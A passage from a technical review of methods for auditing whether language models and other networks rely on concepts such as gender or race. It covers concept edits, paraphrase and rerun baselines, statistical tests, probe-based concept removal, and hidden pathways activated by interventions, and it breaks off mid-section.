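3. Pass z′ to the later layers and record the new output.

The search in step 2 minimises

λ × (mismatch between the probe's reading of z′ and the desired values) + (distance between z and z′)

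A larger λ enforces the desired values more strictly but changes the activations more. The search takes the values of all the concepts into account, unlike an edit along a single concept direction, so it can change one while keeping the probe's readings of the others roughly constant. However, the direction that best predicts a concept may differ from the direction in which the concept moves the activations. Pahde and colleagues pointed out this weakness of separators for TCAV, and it also applies here.

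Laguna and colleagues call a network intervenable if such edits improve its predictions. They define intervenability as

average of (loss of the original prediction − loss after the edit)

If entering the true concept values lowers the average loss from 0.6 to 0.4, the intervenability is 0.2. Like the average causal effect, intervenability can be zero even when every prediction depends on the concepts.

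The edits helped ordinary networks on animal photographs but not on two large collections of chest X-rays. The X-ray task was to decide whether an image showed any abnormality, and the concepts were specific findings such as edema, so supplying their true values should have helped a great deal. Laguna and colleagues suggest that the networks may not rely strongly on these findings. The edits may also have missed the information that the later layers use, since the probe's average AUC for the concepts was only 0.74 on one collection.

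Training the later layers to respond to the edits solved the problem, and corrections then helped these networks more than they helped a bottleneck model. But this training is meant to make the network rely more on the concepts, so an audit of the retrained network does not show what the original relied on.

### People working with these models

The correction experiments described so far mostly took the new values from existing labels. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) instead gave many of their participants sliders for changing the concept values. Twelve skin specialists and trainees each diagnosed ten photographs with help from a bottleneck model, and 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with help from one.

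People used the sliders to correct errors and to explore how the model responded. The researchers classed 48 of the specialists' 93 changes as corrections, compared with 83 of the card players' 243. Only 14 of the specialists' changes altered the model's diagnosis. Furby and colleagues conclude that the models often did not weigh the concepts as people expected. Changing the concept values often made them more accurate without improving the model's decision.

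The specialists who made no changes agreed with the model 81.8% of the time, although it was right about only 70% of the photographs. On photographs where specialists used the sliders, they agreed with the model's original diagnosis 65.6% of the time. Furby and colleagues infer that the sliders helped people trust the model about as much as its accuracy warranted. But specialists may have used the sliders when they already disagreed with the diagnosis.

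Card players agreed with the model 86.7% of the time when they used the sliders and 77.1% of the time when they did not. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, which counted a match with any of the model's suggestions, and each slider change could produce a new one. Players who used the sliders agreed with the model's original suggestion 76.7% of the time, almost the same as without the sliders.

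Seeing the concept values improved the card players' accuracy, but being able to change them brought no further significant gain. With the less accurate of two blackjack models, players who had sliders but no heat maps chose the best move 84.3% of the time if they used the sliders and 75.7% if they did not. With the more accurate model, those who used the sliders chose the best move less often (83.8%) than those who did not (86.6%).

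## Control conditions and statistical tests

A model's decision can change after a tester changes a concept, even if the model doesn't rely on that concept. Almost any edit can affect a language model's answer, and because models usually choose their words partly at random, they can give two different answers to the same text. The tester therefore has to know how often the decision would have changed anyway.

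### How often a model disagrees with itself

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured how often AI agents' decisions vary between repeated runs with the same input. The agents handled made-up patients in several steps, from triage to prescription. The researchers ran each of 16 cases ten times and compared every pair of runs. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, decisions differed in 8.7% of the comparisons. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

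Switching off random sampling removed all disagreement between outputs in three of the four models run locally. The outputs of a model accessed through a commercial service still disagreed in 2.3% of comparisons.

Bellibatlu and colleagues call this rate the instability floor, and they work out how it combines with a real effect. If a model approves one version of an application with probability p and the other with probability q, the expected flip rate is

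p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = average of the two floors + (p − q)²

where the floors are 2p(1 − p) and 2q(1 − q). Suppose a change of religion lowers an applicant's chance of approval from 0.95 to 0.85. The floors are 9.5% and 25.5%, which average 17.5%, and the flip rate is 18.5%. The applicant's risk of rejection has tripled, but the flip rate is only one point above the floor. A flip rate close to the floor is therefore no evidence that a model is fair.

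The direction of the flips is far more informative. Among 2,000 such applicants, about 285 would lose approval when the religion changed, and about 85 would gain it. If religion had no effect, the two numbers would be roughly equal.

### Every edit also changes the wording

Rerunning an identical prompt measures only the randomness in the model's answers, not its reaction to the words that a concept edit changes. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in terms of causal inference. "The effect of gender" is a single quantity only if every way of signalling gender has the same effect, a condition called treatment variation irrelevance. A concept can reach a language model only as text, so every edit is a compound treatment that combines the concept with its wording.

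One remedy is to use several wordings. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, used two names for each combination of race and sex.

Yang and colleagues measure how much rewording a text matters when its meaning stays the same. They count the tokens (the words and word pieces a model reads) that the concept edit changes and divide by the length of the original. Then they ask GPT-5.2 to paraphrase the original while changing the same share of tokens, allowing up to 50 attempts to come within half a percentage point. If none succeeds, they normally take the closest attempt that changes less than the target. In one message of 58 tokens, switching the gender changes one token, and the matching paraphrase also changes one, replacing "somewhat intense ache" with "fairly intense ache".

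Matching the length of the edits matters because longer edits cause more flips. When Yang and colleagues raised the share of changed tokens from 5% to 60%, the flip rate for one medical question rose from 6% to 14%. Without matching, a one-word gender swap would look harmless compared with a paraphrase of the whole text, and a complete rewrite would look harmful compared with a one-word paraphrase.

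The first test used 919 diagnosis questions from medical exams, excluding those where gender matters clinically. In an 8-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1, swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of the answers and paraphrasing changed 14.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). In a 70-billion-parameter model, the rates were 7.4% and 6.0%, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.04). Without the paraphrases as a control, the smaller model would have seemed more sensitive to gender, but only the larger one changed its answers significantly more often after gender swaps than after paraphrasing.

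### An earlier medical study, reanalysed

MedPerturb, an earlier study of clinical decisions, reported that models react to a patient's gender and writing style. Yang and colleagues repeated its analysis on two Llama 3.1 models with 100 patient cases. They edited the cases in four ways: swapping the gender, removing it, adding expressions of uncertainty, and adding colourful language such as exclamations. For each edit, they asked three yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient could manage at home, and applied five outcome measures, making 120 tests across the two models.

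Only five of them showed a larger effect than paraphrasing, all for colourful language in the smaller model and none for gender. These five results warrant some caution, because edits to colourful language often changed so many tokens that GPT-5.2 could not match the number in its paraphrases. In an extreme case, the edit changed 222 tokens and the paraphrase only 142.

Such a strict baseline might hide real effects, so Yang and colleagues also tested this baseline on a question whose answer depends on gender. They swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The smaller model changed its answer in 87% of cases, 84 percentage points more often than after a paraphrase. Raising the patient's age by one year, which should not affect the answer, had no clear effect.

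Reruns of the same prompt served as another control. Of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed more change than reruns did, but 12 of those 14 showed no more change than paraphrasing did on any measure. The two comparisons used different statistics, so wording may not explain the whole drop from 14 to 2. Still, a tester who controlled only for randomness would have reported many more effects.

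A paraphrase can slightly change the meaning of a clinical text, which raises the baseline that a swap's effect must exceed. With 100 cases, the tests could also miss small effects. So the gender result shows only that the effect of a swap was indistinguishable from that of rewording, not that gender had no effect.

### Flips, divergence and direction

The outcome measure also affects how much a test can detect. If a model's probability of answering "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, "yes" is still the more likely answer, so the flip rate does not count the change.

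A divergence compares the probabilities themselves. Yang and colleagues use two, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is built from it:

KL(P‖Q) = sum over answers of P × log₂(P/Q)

JSD = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

Here P and Q are the model's probabilities before and after the edit, and M is their average. JSD is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. It is 0.02 for the fall from 0.95 to 0.85 and would be the same for a rise from 0.85 to 0.95, so it measures the change but not its direction.

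A signed measure keeps the direction. The log-odds of "yes", ln(p/(1 − p)), fall from 2.94 to 1.73 in the example, a change of −1.21. To average such changes over many texts, Yang and colleagues fit a regression whose coefficient is

β = average of d × (log-odds after the swap − log-odds after the paraphrase)

where d is +1 for a swap to female and −1 for a swap to male. Suppose swaps to female change the log-odds by −0.3 on average and equally many swaps to male change them by +0.7. Then β is (−0.3 − 0.7)/2 = −0.5. The part common to both kinds of swap, a push of +0.2, cancels out.

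They used this measure on 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses, with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. In Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, changing a biography to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.49. The flip rate was only 0.7 percentage points higher than for paraphrases, because the log-odds were typically so far from zero that a shift of 0.5 rarely changed the answer. In a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, the 8-billion-parameter version's excess flips were not statistically significant, but its signed effect of −0.55 was highly significant. Comparison with the paraphrase baseline can therefore reveal even a small real gender effect.

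The choice of measure also weakens one of Yang and colleagues' negative results. They reanalysed DiscrimEval, a set of 70 decisions about people described by age, race and gender. Describing the person as Black instead of white raised the log-odds of "yes" in the larger Llama model by 1.00 on average, yet none of the 14 demographic contrasts had a larger measured effect than paraphrasing. None of the five measures used in this analysis records whether an edit favours "yes" or "no". Suppose a paraphrase raises the log-odds by 1 in half the scenarios and lowers them by 1 in the rest, while the change of race raises them by 1 in every scenario. The two edits could produce similar divergences, although only the change of race consistently favours one group.

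A signed test also needs the paraphrases as a control, because rewording can shift a model's outputs in one direction. When Yang and colleagues repeated an older study of pain treatment with GPT-2, they compared the average probability of refusing treatment between the two groups in each of 28 demographic pairs. Five differences were significant after correction for the number of tests. The matching paraphrases, which left the patient's group unchanged, produced 18 significant differences.

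### A test for paired decisions

Arcuschin and colleagues used McNemar's test to compare the flips in each direction. For example, suppose a lender's model judges 1,000 pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's gender. It gives both versions the same answer in 960 pairs. Of the 40 discordant pairs, it approves only the woman in 28 and only the man in 12. The gap in approval rates is (28 − 12)/1,000, or 1.6 percentage points.

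If gender had no effect, each discordant pair would be equally likely to favour either version, like the toss of a coin. The test statistic is

(28 − 12)² / (28 + 12) = 256/40 = 6.4

The probability of a split at least this uneven occurring by chance, the p-value, is about 0.011. An exact binomial calculation gives 0.017. The 960 other pairs affect the size of the gap but not the test statistic.

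Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that the exact test is valid even with only one answer per version, because randomness in the model's answers adds, on average, as many flips in one direction as in the other. But a reaction to wording, such as a rare name like "Neila", would push the flips in one direction, so their software includes control versions with a sham attribute and with a rare word.

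### Many concepts and repeated looks

If a tester tries 20 concepts that have no effect, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm (a p-value below 0.05) is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/20 = 0.0025. At this threshold, the lender's result, with a p-value of 0.011, is no longer significant. With 40 discordant pairs, the split would have to be at least 30 to 10 to reach significance.

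Young and Matthews used a less strict correction for their largest set of tests. It controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. This correction suits a first search, where a few false alarms do little harm because the tester will check each finding again.

Checking the results several times creates the same problem. A tester who runs the test after each of five equal batches and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05 has about a 14% chance of a false alarm. In their automated search for biases, Arcuschin and colleagues avoid this with a threshold that starts out extremely strict:

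threshold = 2 × (1 − Φ(z/√t))

Here t is the share of inputs tested so far, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and z is the value that gives the intended final threshold when t = 1. For a final threshold of 0.0025, z is 3.02.

| Share of inputs tested | p-value needed to stop |
|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.0000000015 |
| One half | 0.00002 |
| All | 0.0025 |

The three thresholds add up to only slightly more than 0.0025, so the two early looks hardly increase the risk of a false alarm, and a very strong effect can still end the test early. Once a concept has at least 25 discordant pairs, the program also estimates by simulation its chance of reaching significance and drops the concept if that chance is below 1%. Together, these two early-stopping rules saved about a third of the work.

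### The chance of finding a real effect

Stricter thresholds lower a test's power, which is its probability of detecting an effect that exists. Suppose the lender's model favours women in 70% of discordant pairs. With 40 such pairs, the test has about a 70% chance of reaching p < 0.05 but a 31% chance of reaching p < 0.0025. Tripling the number of applications, which would give about 120 discordant pairs, raises the chance of reaching p < 0.0025 to about 93%.

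Low power also exaggerates the effects a test detects. With 40 discordant pairs, a result must split at least 30 to 10 to pass the stricter threshold, which is a gap of at least 2.0 points. Every result that passes therefore overstates the true gap of 1.6 points. Arcuschin and colleagues say their effect sizes should be read as lower bounds because their strict rules suppress borderline findings. Those rules are a good reason to think there are more biases than they found, but they make the measured sizes more likely to be too high than too low.

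When a test finds no significant effect, its power determines how large an effect it could have missed. Young and Matthews tested 17 language models on descriptions of patients in pain, and none of 1,386 comparisons by race and sex was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. For pain ratings, they also showed that every difference was smaller than one point on a scale from 0 to 10. For opioid prescriptions, their study of four of the models could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points, so they report only that they detected no difference.

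An equivalence test requires a margin, the largest difference the tester is willing to ignore. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) uses a margin of 0.090 points, the size of an effect reported in an earlier study. None of its 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction, and the data excluded effects above 0.084 points. That bound is only slightly below the margin, but it is more informative than a p-value above 0.05.

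### Controls for changes inside the model

Changes to activations need controls of their own, since a large enough push in any direction will alter a model's output.

| Control | Explanation it rules out | Explanation it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions of equal length | Any push of this size has the same effect | The model is more sensitive to the tested direction for reasons unrelated to the concept |
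| Random directions among those in which activations vary most | Any direction that the model uses heavily has the same effect | The way the tester computed the direction produces the effect |
| Directions computed after shuffling the labels | The method of computing a direction produces the effect regardless of the labels | Another difference between the labelled groups produces it |
| Random latents that match in number, frequency and strength | Removing any similar set of latents has the same effect | The latents' labels are wrong |
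| Reconstruction by the sparse autoencoder without ablation | Errors in the reconstruction produce the effect | Removing any other latent would do the same |

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, compared the first three controls. They tested a direction meant to make Qwen3-14B stick to the truth instead of agreeing with the user. Vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts, so they adjusted the strength of each one until it changed the model's predictions on unrelated texts by about the same KL divergence. They tried 320 directions of each kind and calculated

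p = (1 + number of control directions with at least as large an effect) / (1 + number tried)

With n control directions, the smallest possible p is 1/(n + 1). For 100 directions that is 1/101, or about 0.03 after correcting for three kinds of control. Luo and colleagues wanted p < 0.01, so 100 would not have been enough. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses only five random vectors of equal length. That is enough to subtract a typical random effect, but a p-value calculated this way could not fall below 1/6.

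None of the 320 fully random directions matched the tested direction's average effect, nor did any of the 320 that Luo and colleagues drew from the eight main directions of variation. Four of the 320 shuffled directions matched it, giving a p-value of 0.016, so the tested direction failed their threshold for that control.

The failure is less damaging than it sounds, because the shuffled directions that matched the tested direction's effect were partial copies of it. To shuffle the labels, Luo and colleagues reversed about half of the example pairs, chosen at random, before averaging the differences within pairs. These differences resembled one another, so the average often still pointed roughly along the original direction. A quarter of the shuffled directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the original, and the four that matched its effect were all above 0.8. Luo and colleagues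 therefore advise testers to report how similar the control directions are to the tested one. By contrast, Raj (2026) found in *How Far Can You Steer?* that steering directions for seven behaviours clearly outperformed random, shuffled and KL-matched controls.

For sparse autoencoders, Hoang and colleagues' matched random sets are the equivalent control. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, also match the length of the vector that the ablation removes, since a few strong latents can contribute more to an activation than many weak ones. Comparison with random latents can be informative even when the targeted effect is small. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), ablating 26 latents associated with self-correction lowered Llama 3.3's self-correction rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while ablating matched random latents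 raised it slightly, to 4.2%.

Running the autoencoder without ablating anything shows the damage from its imperfect reconstruction of the activations. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) cites a finding that reconstruction errors harm a model's predictions more than random errors of the same size, although follow-up studies found no such difference with another kind of random error. A tester can avoid the question by using the reconstruction as the baseline, as Sharma did in the aircraft experiment.

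## When an intervention changes more than the concept

A comparison with random directions can show that a concept direction matters to a model, but not that the direction carries only the concept. If a direction for "male" also carries information about profession, removing it will harm even a classifier that uses only profession. Even when a direction carries only the concept, the results can be misleading, because the edit may create an activation that no real input would produce, and the network's response to it may have little to do with its normal behaviour.

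### A gender direction that also carries profession

*Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) examines methods that train a probe to predict a concept and then remove whatever the probe uses. It proves that a probe may use other features even when the concept's own features are enough to classify every example correctly.

The proof is about probes trained for the largest margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. Suppose a layer has one neuron for profession, positive for doctors, and one for gender, positive for men. In the table below, the gender neuron alone separates men from women with a margin of 1. The examples nearest to that boundary are male doctors and female nurses, so tilting the boundary to use profession as well moves it away from them. The best direction is (1, 2), scaled to length 1, which has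 a margin of 1.34.

| Group | Activation (profession, gender) | After removing the probe's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Male doctors | (1, 1) | (0.4, −0.2) |
| Female doctors | (1, −2) | (1.6, −0.8) |
| Male nurses | (−1, 2) | (−1.6, 0.8) |
| Female nurses | (−1, −1) | (−0.4, 0.2) |

Now take a classifier that answers "doctor" whenever the profession neuron is positive, and so ignores gender. In terms of the original values, the removal changes its score from the value for profession to

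0.8 × profession − 0.4 × gender

Male doctors now score 0.4 and female doctors 1.6. A male doctor whose gender neuron was at 3 would score −0.4, and the classifier would label him a nurse. The attempt to remove gender has made a fair classifier depend on it. The four remaining activations also lie on a single line, so a second round of removal would leave nothing.

A difference between group averages can have the same problem. If 80% of the men are doctors and 80% of the women are nurses, the averages are (0.6, 1.2) and (−0.6, −1.2), and the difference again points along (1, 2). If all four combinations of gender and profession are equally common, it points along the gender neuron alone. Balancing the data this way does not correct the largest-margin probe, because its direction depends only on the examples nearest the boundary.

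### Removing a concept that the classifier never used

To test this, Kumar and colleagues needed classifiers that they knew ignored the concept. They generated 1,000 artificial sentences of ten random words, and the task was to recognise the sentences made up of number words, such as "fifteen". The unwanted concept was length, which they introduced by adding the word "pad" ten times to sentences with number words. They measured the correlation as

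κ = share of examples in which the task label and the concept label match

A κ of 0.5 means that the labels are unrelated, and a κ of 1 means that they always match.

They trained the classifier only on sentences with the same value for length, so length could not help it. Then they froze the classifier and removed length by repeated projection, the method from *Amnesic Probing*, using datasets with different values of κ. The removal should have made no difference, but at every κ accuracy eventually fell to 50%, no better than guessing. It fell faster when κ was higher.

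Stopping early did not solve the problem. At a κ of 0.8, by the time accuracy first dropped, changing a sentence's length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it had before the removal.

Kumar and colleagues found similar damage on real text. One classifier predicted whether a sentence contradicted another, and the concept was the presence of words such as "never". Two others classified tweets, with the author's gender or race as the concept. When the task and concept labels were correlated, removing the concept reduced the first classifier's accuracy to chance and that of the other two to below 60%. Each probe was trained for only one pass over the data before each projection, so some directions may have been estimated poorly. But accuracy did not collapse when the labels were unrelated, so the correlation must be the main cause.

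A probe can also appear to detect a concept that the activations do not contain. Kumar and colleagues trained a probe on the activations of a classifier that ignored the concept. When the concept and task labels were unrelated, the probe did no better than guessing. As they raised κ, the correlation between the labels, the probe became more accurate even though the network was the same, because it was predicting the concept from the task features. A tester with only correlated data would have concluded that the network represented the concept.

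Accuracy can therefore drop after a removal either because the model used the concept or because the removal also took out task information. The control in *Amnesic Probing*, which removes random directions, cannot distinguish these explanations, because a random direction is unlikely to carry much task information. This weakens the evidence that BERT relies on part of speech, which is closely tied to the word BERT had to predict.

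Kumar and colleagues recommend trying any removal method on a classifier that ignores the concept, where every change is damage. They also propose a score for the damage:

spuriousness = |1 − (accuracy on minority groups) / (accuracy of a clean classifier on the same groups)|

The minority groups contain the examples that break the correlation, such as female doctors and male nurses. If a classifier gets 60% of these examples right and one that ignores gender gets 80%, the score is 0.25. On the artificial sentences, this score agreed well with the effect of actually changing the length.

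Removal by further training has a similar weakness. Kumar and colleagues trained networks both to do their task and to make a probe for the concept fail. For contradictions, this training reduced reliance on the concept but left much of that reliance in place, and for the tweets it made no significant difference. The training also caused a classifier that had ignored the concept to start using it. CausaLM trains against a probe too, but its extra loss term protects a related concept, so it may do less damage. The corresponding problem in concept bottleneck models is leakage.

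### Activations that no real input produces

Suppose a layer of a loan model has two neurons, A and B, and every real application produces an activation within 1 of (0, 0). One application has the activation (1, 0) and another has (0, 1). A tester who copies the value of B from the second into the first gets (1, 1). This point is 1.41 from (0, 0), so no real application would produce it. Researchers call such an activation divergent.

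The later layers determine whether the divergence does any harm. If the model's score is simply A, the new value of B has no effect, and the tester correctly concludes that the model ignores B. But suppose the score is

A − 4 × max(0, A + B − 1.5)

For real applications, A + B never exceeds 1.41, so the second term is zero and the score again equals A. But at (1, 1) the second term is 2, so the score falls from 1 to −1. The tester sees an approval turn into a rejection and concludes that the model relies on B, although B never affects the score of a real application.

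Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, use the term "hidden pathway" for a computation that, like this second term, is inactive on natural inputs but becomes active under an intervention. They also show that divergence is hard to avoid. If the real activations fill a convex region (one without dents or holes), some swap of single values will produce an activation outside it, unless the region is a box with sides parallel to the axes.

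Adding the difference between two group averages can activate a hidden pathway too. Grant and colleagues constructed a small network and added this difference to two examples of class B, and the network then classified both as class A. For one of them, the change came entirely from a unit that had been zero for every real example. Limiting a steering step to the distance between the group averages is therefore sensible, but it doesn't guarantee that the step will avoid activating hidden pathways.

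Grant and colleagues then measured how far edited activations diverge from real ones in language models from the Llama family. They tested three kinds of edit: adding differences between average activations, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS trains a direction so that copying an activation's position along it from one run into another changes the model's answer as the tester predicts. Their measure was the earth mover's distance, which is roughly how far the points of one set must move to turn it into the other. For all three edits, this distance was larger than the distance between two sets of real activations. The researchers stress that this divergence does not make the methods' conclusions wrong.

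To reduce divergence, they add a loss to the training of DAS. For each edit, they collect real activations from inputs that already have the concept values the edit should produce, and average them. The loss is

½ × (distance from the edited activation to this average)² − ½ × (cosine similarity between the two)

In a 7-billion-parameter language model, giving this loss a small weight reduced the divergence without making the edits less successful. On an artificial task with ten classes, training only on a version of this loss reduced the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and the edits still worked in more than 99% of cases. Directions trained this way also worked better on classes left out of training.

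The loss reduces both harmless and harmful divergence, and Grant and colleagues warn that a smaller distance does not guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive. The loss also needs real inputs with the right combination of concepts, which may not exist. For example, no patient notes could supply the average for a pregnant man with prostate cancer.

### The dispute over misleading directions

DAS is especially vulnerable to hidden pathways because its training rewards any direction that changes the answer, whatever the reason. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how this can happen. Suppose one neuron in a loan model records the applicant's race, but no later layer uses that neuron's output. A second neuron could change the decision, but it is zero for every applicant. Two versions of an application that differ only in race have activations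 (1, 0) and (−1, 0) in these two neurons.

Copying either neuron's value from the first version into the second doesn't change the decision. But copying the first version's position along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71), which combines the two neurons, turns (−1, 0) into (0, 1). This activates the second neuron and changes the decision, so the tester would wrongly conclude that the model relies on race. Copying the whole activation would expose the mistake, because it gives (1, 0) and leaves the decision unchanged.

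Makelov and colleagues found a real case in a task where a language model must choose which of two names correctly completes a sentence. DAS found a direction that seemed to encode the order of the names. The direction was in an MLP layer, a part of the network that processes each word's activation separately, but earlier work had found that this layer contributed very little to the task. Makelov and colleagues argue that such directions probably exist in every MLP layer between two components where one passes a feature to the other. They think the residual stream, the running total that all layers read from and add to, is less prone to the problem.

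In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the cases found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of Makelov and colleagues' paper, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). The two groups agree that misleading directions can exist, and disagree mainly about how to recognise them and how often they occur.

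### Planting hidden pathways on purpose

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which edits succeed for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this problem by planting hidden pathways in GPT-2, two sizes of Pythia, and Qwen2.5-7B. In one task, the models continue sentences such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". In the other, they choose between "is" and "are". Each planted unit computes

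a = max(0, u · x − b)

The input to a later layer is x, and u is a fixed direction. The threshold b is slightly higher than any value u · x reaches on the test prompts, so the unit outputs zero on all of them and doesn't change the model's answers. An edit that pushes u · x above b activates the unit, which can change the answer.

Liu and Chen compared each edit's result with the planted units on and off. An edit that gave the intended answer only with the units on had succeeded through the wrong mechanism. They ran 1,405,500 edits in 928 setups.

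Liu and Chen first tried to identify these false successes by measuring how far the edited activation was from real ones. On the gender task, two common distance measures had AUCs between 0.21 and 0.46, all worse than guessing, because the false successes tended to be closer to real activations than the genuine successes. They suggest that a small edit can change the decision through a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one. On the other task, the AUCs never exceeded 0.62. A small distance is therefore not evidence that an edit worked for the right reason.

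Their alternative is to test what happens in the later layers:

1. Run the model on normal prompts. For each answer, record the range of every neuron in the later MLP layers, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end.
2. Make the edit and record the answer and its margin, the difference between the two answers' logits.
3. Repeat the edit, but clamp every later neuron to its range for that answer.
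4. Divide the loss of margin by the typical margin on normal prompts.

Suppose an edit makes the model prefer "she" by 4 logits, clamping reduces this preference to 1 logit, and the typical margin is 3 logits. The result is (4 − 1)/3 = 1, so activity outside the normal range contributed as much as a typical margin.

Some of the planted pathways pushed individual neurons out of their normal range, which the clamping test is designed to detect. Others spread their effect over 128 neurons and kept each one within its range, so only the combination was unusual. For these, Liu and Chen also tried a version of the test that first moves the later activations towards combinations typical of normal prompts. The table gives the AUCs for the gender task.

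| Model | Out of range: distance | Out of range: clamping | In range: distance | In range: clamping | In range: adjusted clamping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.35–0.40 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.35–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.34–0.43 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.21–0.31 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

On the "is" or "are" task, clamping scored 0.88 to 1.00 for out-of-range pathways, and the adjusted version scored 0.75 to 0.90 for in-range pathways, which keep every neuron in its normal range. Detecting in-range pathways remains an unsolved problem, since no version of the test did so reliably on the gender task in GPT-2 or Qwen.

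The experiment also confirmed that DAS tends to find hidden pathways. When Liu and Chen trained it on models with planted out-of-range pathways, those pathways supplied most of the margin in 81% to 100% of its successes on the gender task. In GPT-2, penalizing unusual activations in later layers reduced this share from nearly all to less than 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when they prevented DAS from using the genuine direction, almost all its remaining successes came from the planted pathways, even with the penalty.

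### Hidden pathways in ordinary models

Planted pathways show what can go wrong but not how often, so Liu and Chen ran the clamping test on the unmodified models and counted the successful edits with a result above 1. When they copied whole activations, added differences between averages or used ordinary DAS, such edits made up at most 0.8% of the successes on any task.

Liu and Chen then prevented DAS from using the most obvious directions, to see whether it would find a hidden pathway instead. In Pythia-6.9B, DAS succeeded 2,232 times with the fewest directions excluded, and none of these successes had a result above 1. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, 49 of 154 successes on the "is" or "are" task had a result above 1, as did 10 of 71 on the gender task. Liu and Chen call these higher results candidates, because clamping can exaggerate an effect if later layers react to it.

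The same threshold detected 80% to 94% of false successes that worked through out-of-range planted pathways, but at most 2.6% of those that worked through in-range ones. The low counts in ordinary models are therefore good evidence against false successes through out-of-range pathways, but almost no evidence against those through in-range pathways.

For simple edits, these results support Wu and colleagues' view that misleading directions are uncommon in practice, but they do not settle the dispute. Liu and Chen edited the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues expected fewer problems, and did not search for directions inside MLP layers. The candidates in Qwen also suggest that a search may find a misleading direction in an ordinary model when the genuine one is unavailable.

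### Precautions for an audit

A tester can reduce entanglement by computing the concept direction from balanced data, with equal numbers of male doctors, female doctors, male nurses and female nurses. Computing the direction as a difference between average activations is also safer than training it to change the answer, because training can favor directions that work through hidden pathways.

Steps should be no larger than the shift that a real change to the input produces. Increasing the step gradually also helps. In the loan example, raising neuron B from 0 while neuron A stays at 1 changes nothing until B passes 0.5, which is already outside the range of real applications. An effect that appears only at such values suggests a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen's results show that a small step can also activate one, so limiting the step size is not enough by itself.

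Copying a value from a real input is safer than choosing one. If the two groups are far apart, even the midpoint used in affine editing may be far from almost every input. The tester can instead copy the position from the other version of the same application, though that position may never occur with the rest of the activation on a real input. Copying the whole activation avoids unusual combinations within that layer, but it transfers every other difference between the two versions, including effects of the wording.

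Checks on unrelated tasks can reveal general damage, such as the drop in Gemma-3 12B's exam score after Karvonen and Marks's edit. But a general-knowledge exam would not show whether removing gender from a hiring model also removed information about profession. So the tester also needs a task that depends on a permitted feature correlated with the concept, such as predicting the applicant's profession from the edited activations. Neither check would detect a hidden pathway that affects only the hiring decision.

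The tester should therefore also compare interventions that are likely to fail for different reasons. Two probes trained on the same unbalanced data may share an error, so agreement between them is weak evidence. It is better to compare a probe-based intervention with an edit of the input, because the edit doesn't depend on a concept direction and the model itself computes the resulting activations. In the example with doctors and nurses, removing the probe's direction lowered the male doctors' scores from 1 to 0.4. A perfect edit of the photographs would change only the gender neuron and leave every score the same. The tester would learn from this disagreement that the removal had damaged the information about profession.

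## What positive and negative results show

A tester who edits the input and also changes the model's internals can get four combinations of results. The input edit is the more direct test of reliance, since an internal change tests only the layers after it.

| Input edit | Internal change | Likely reading | Rival explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | Effect | The model relies on the concept, at least partly through the tested representation | Both changes also altered something else, such as a correlated concept |
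| Effect | No effect | The model relies on the concept through another route | The direction was wrong, or a backup pathway took over |
| No effect | Effect | Later layers can respond to the representation, but the tested inputs do not make them | The push was too strong or used a hidden pathway, or a proxy carries the concept in real inputs |
| No effect | No effect | Any reliance is too small for these tests to detect | Proxies, backup pathways or a wrong direction hid it |

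### When the input edit has an effect

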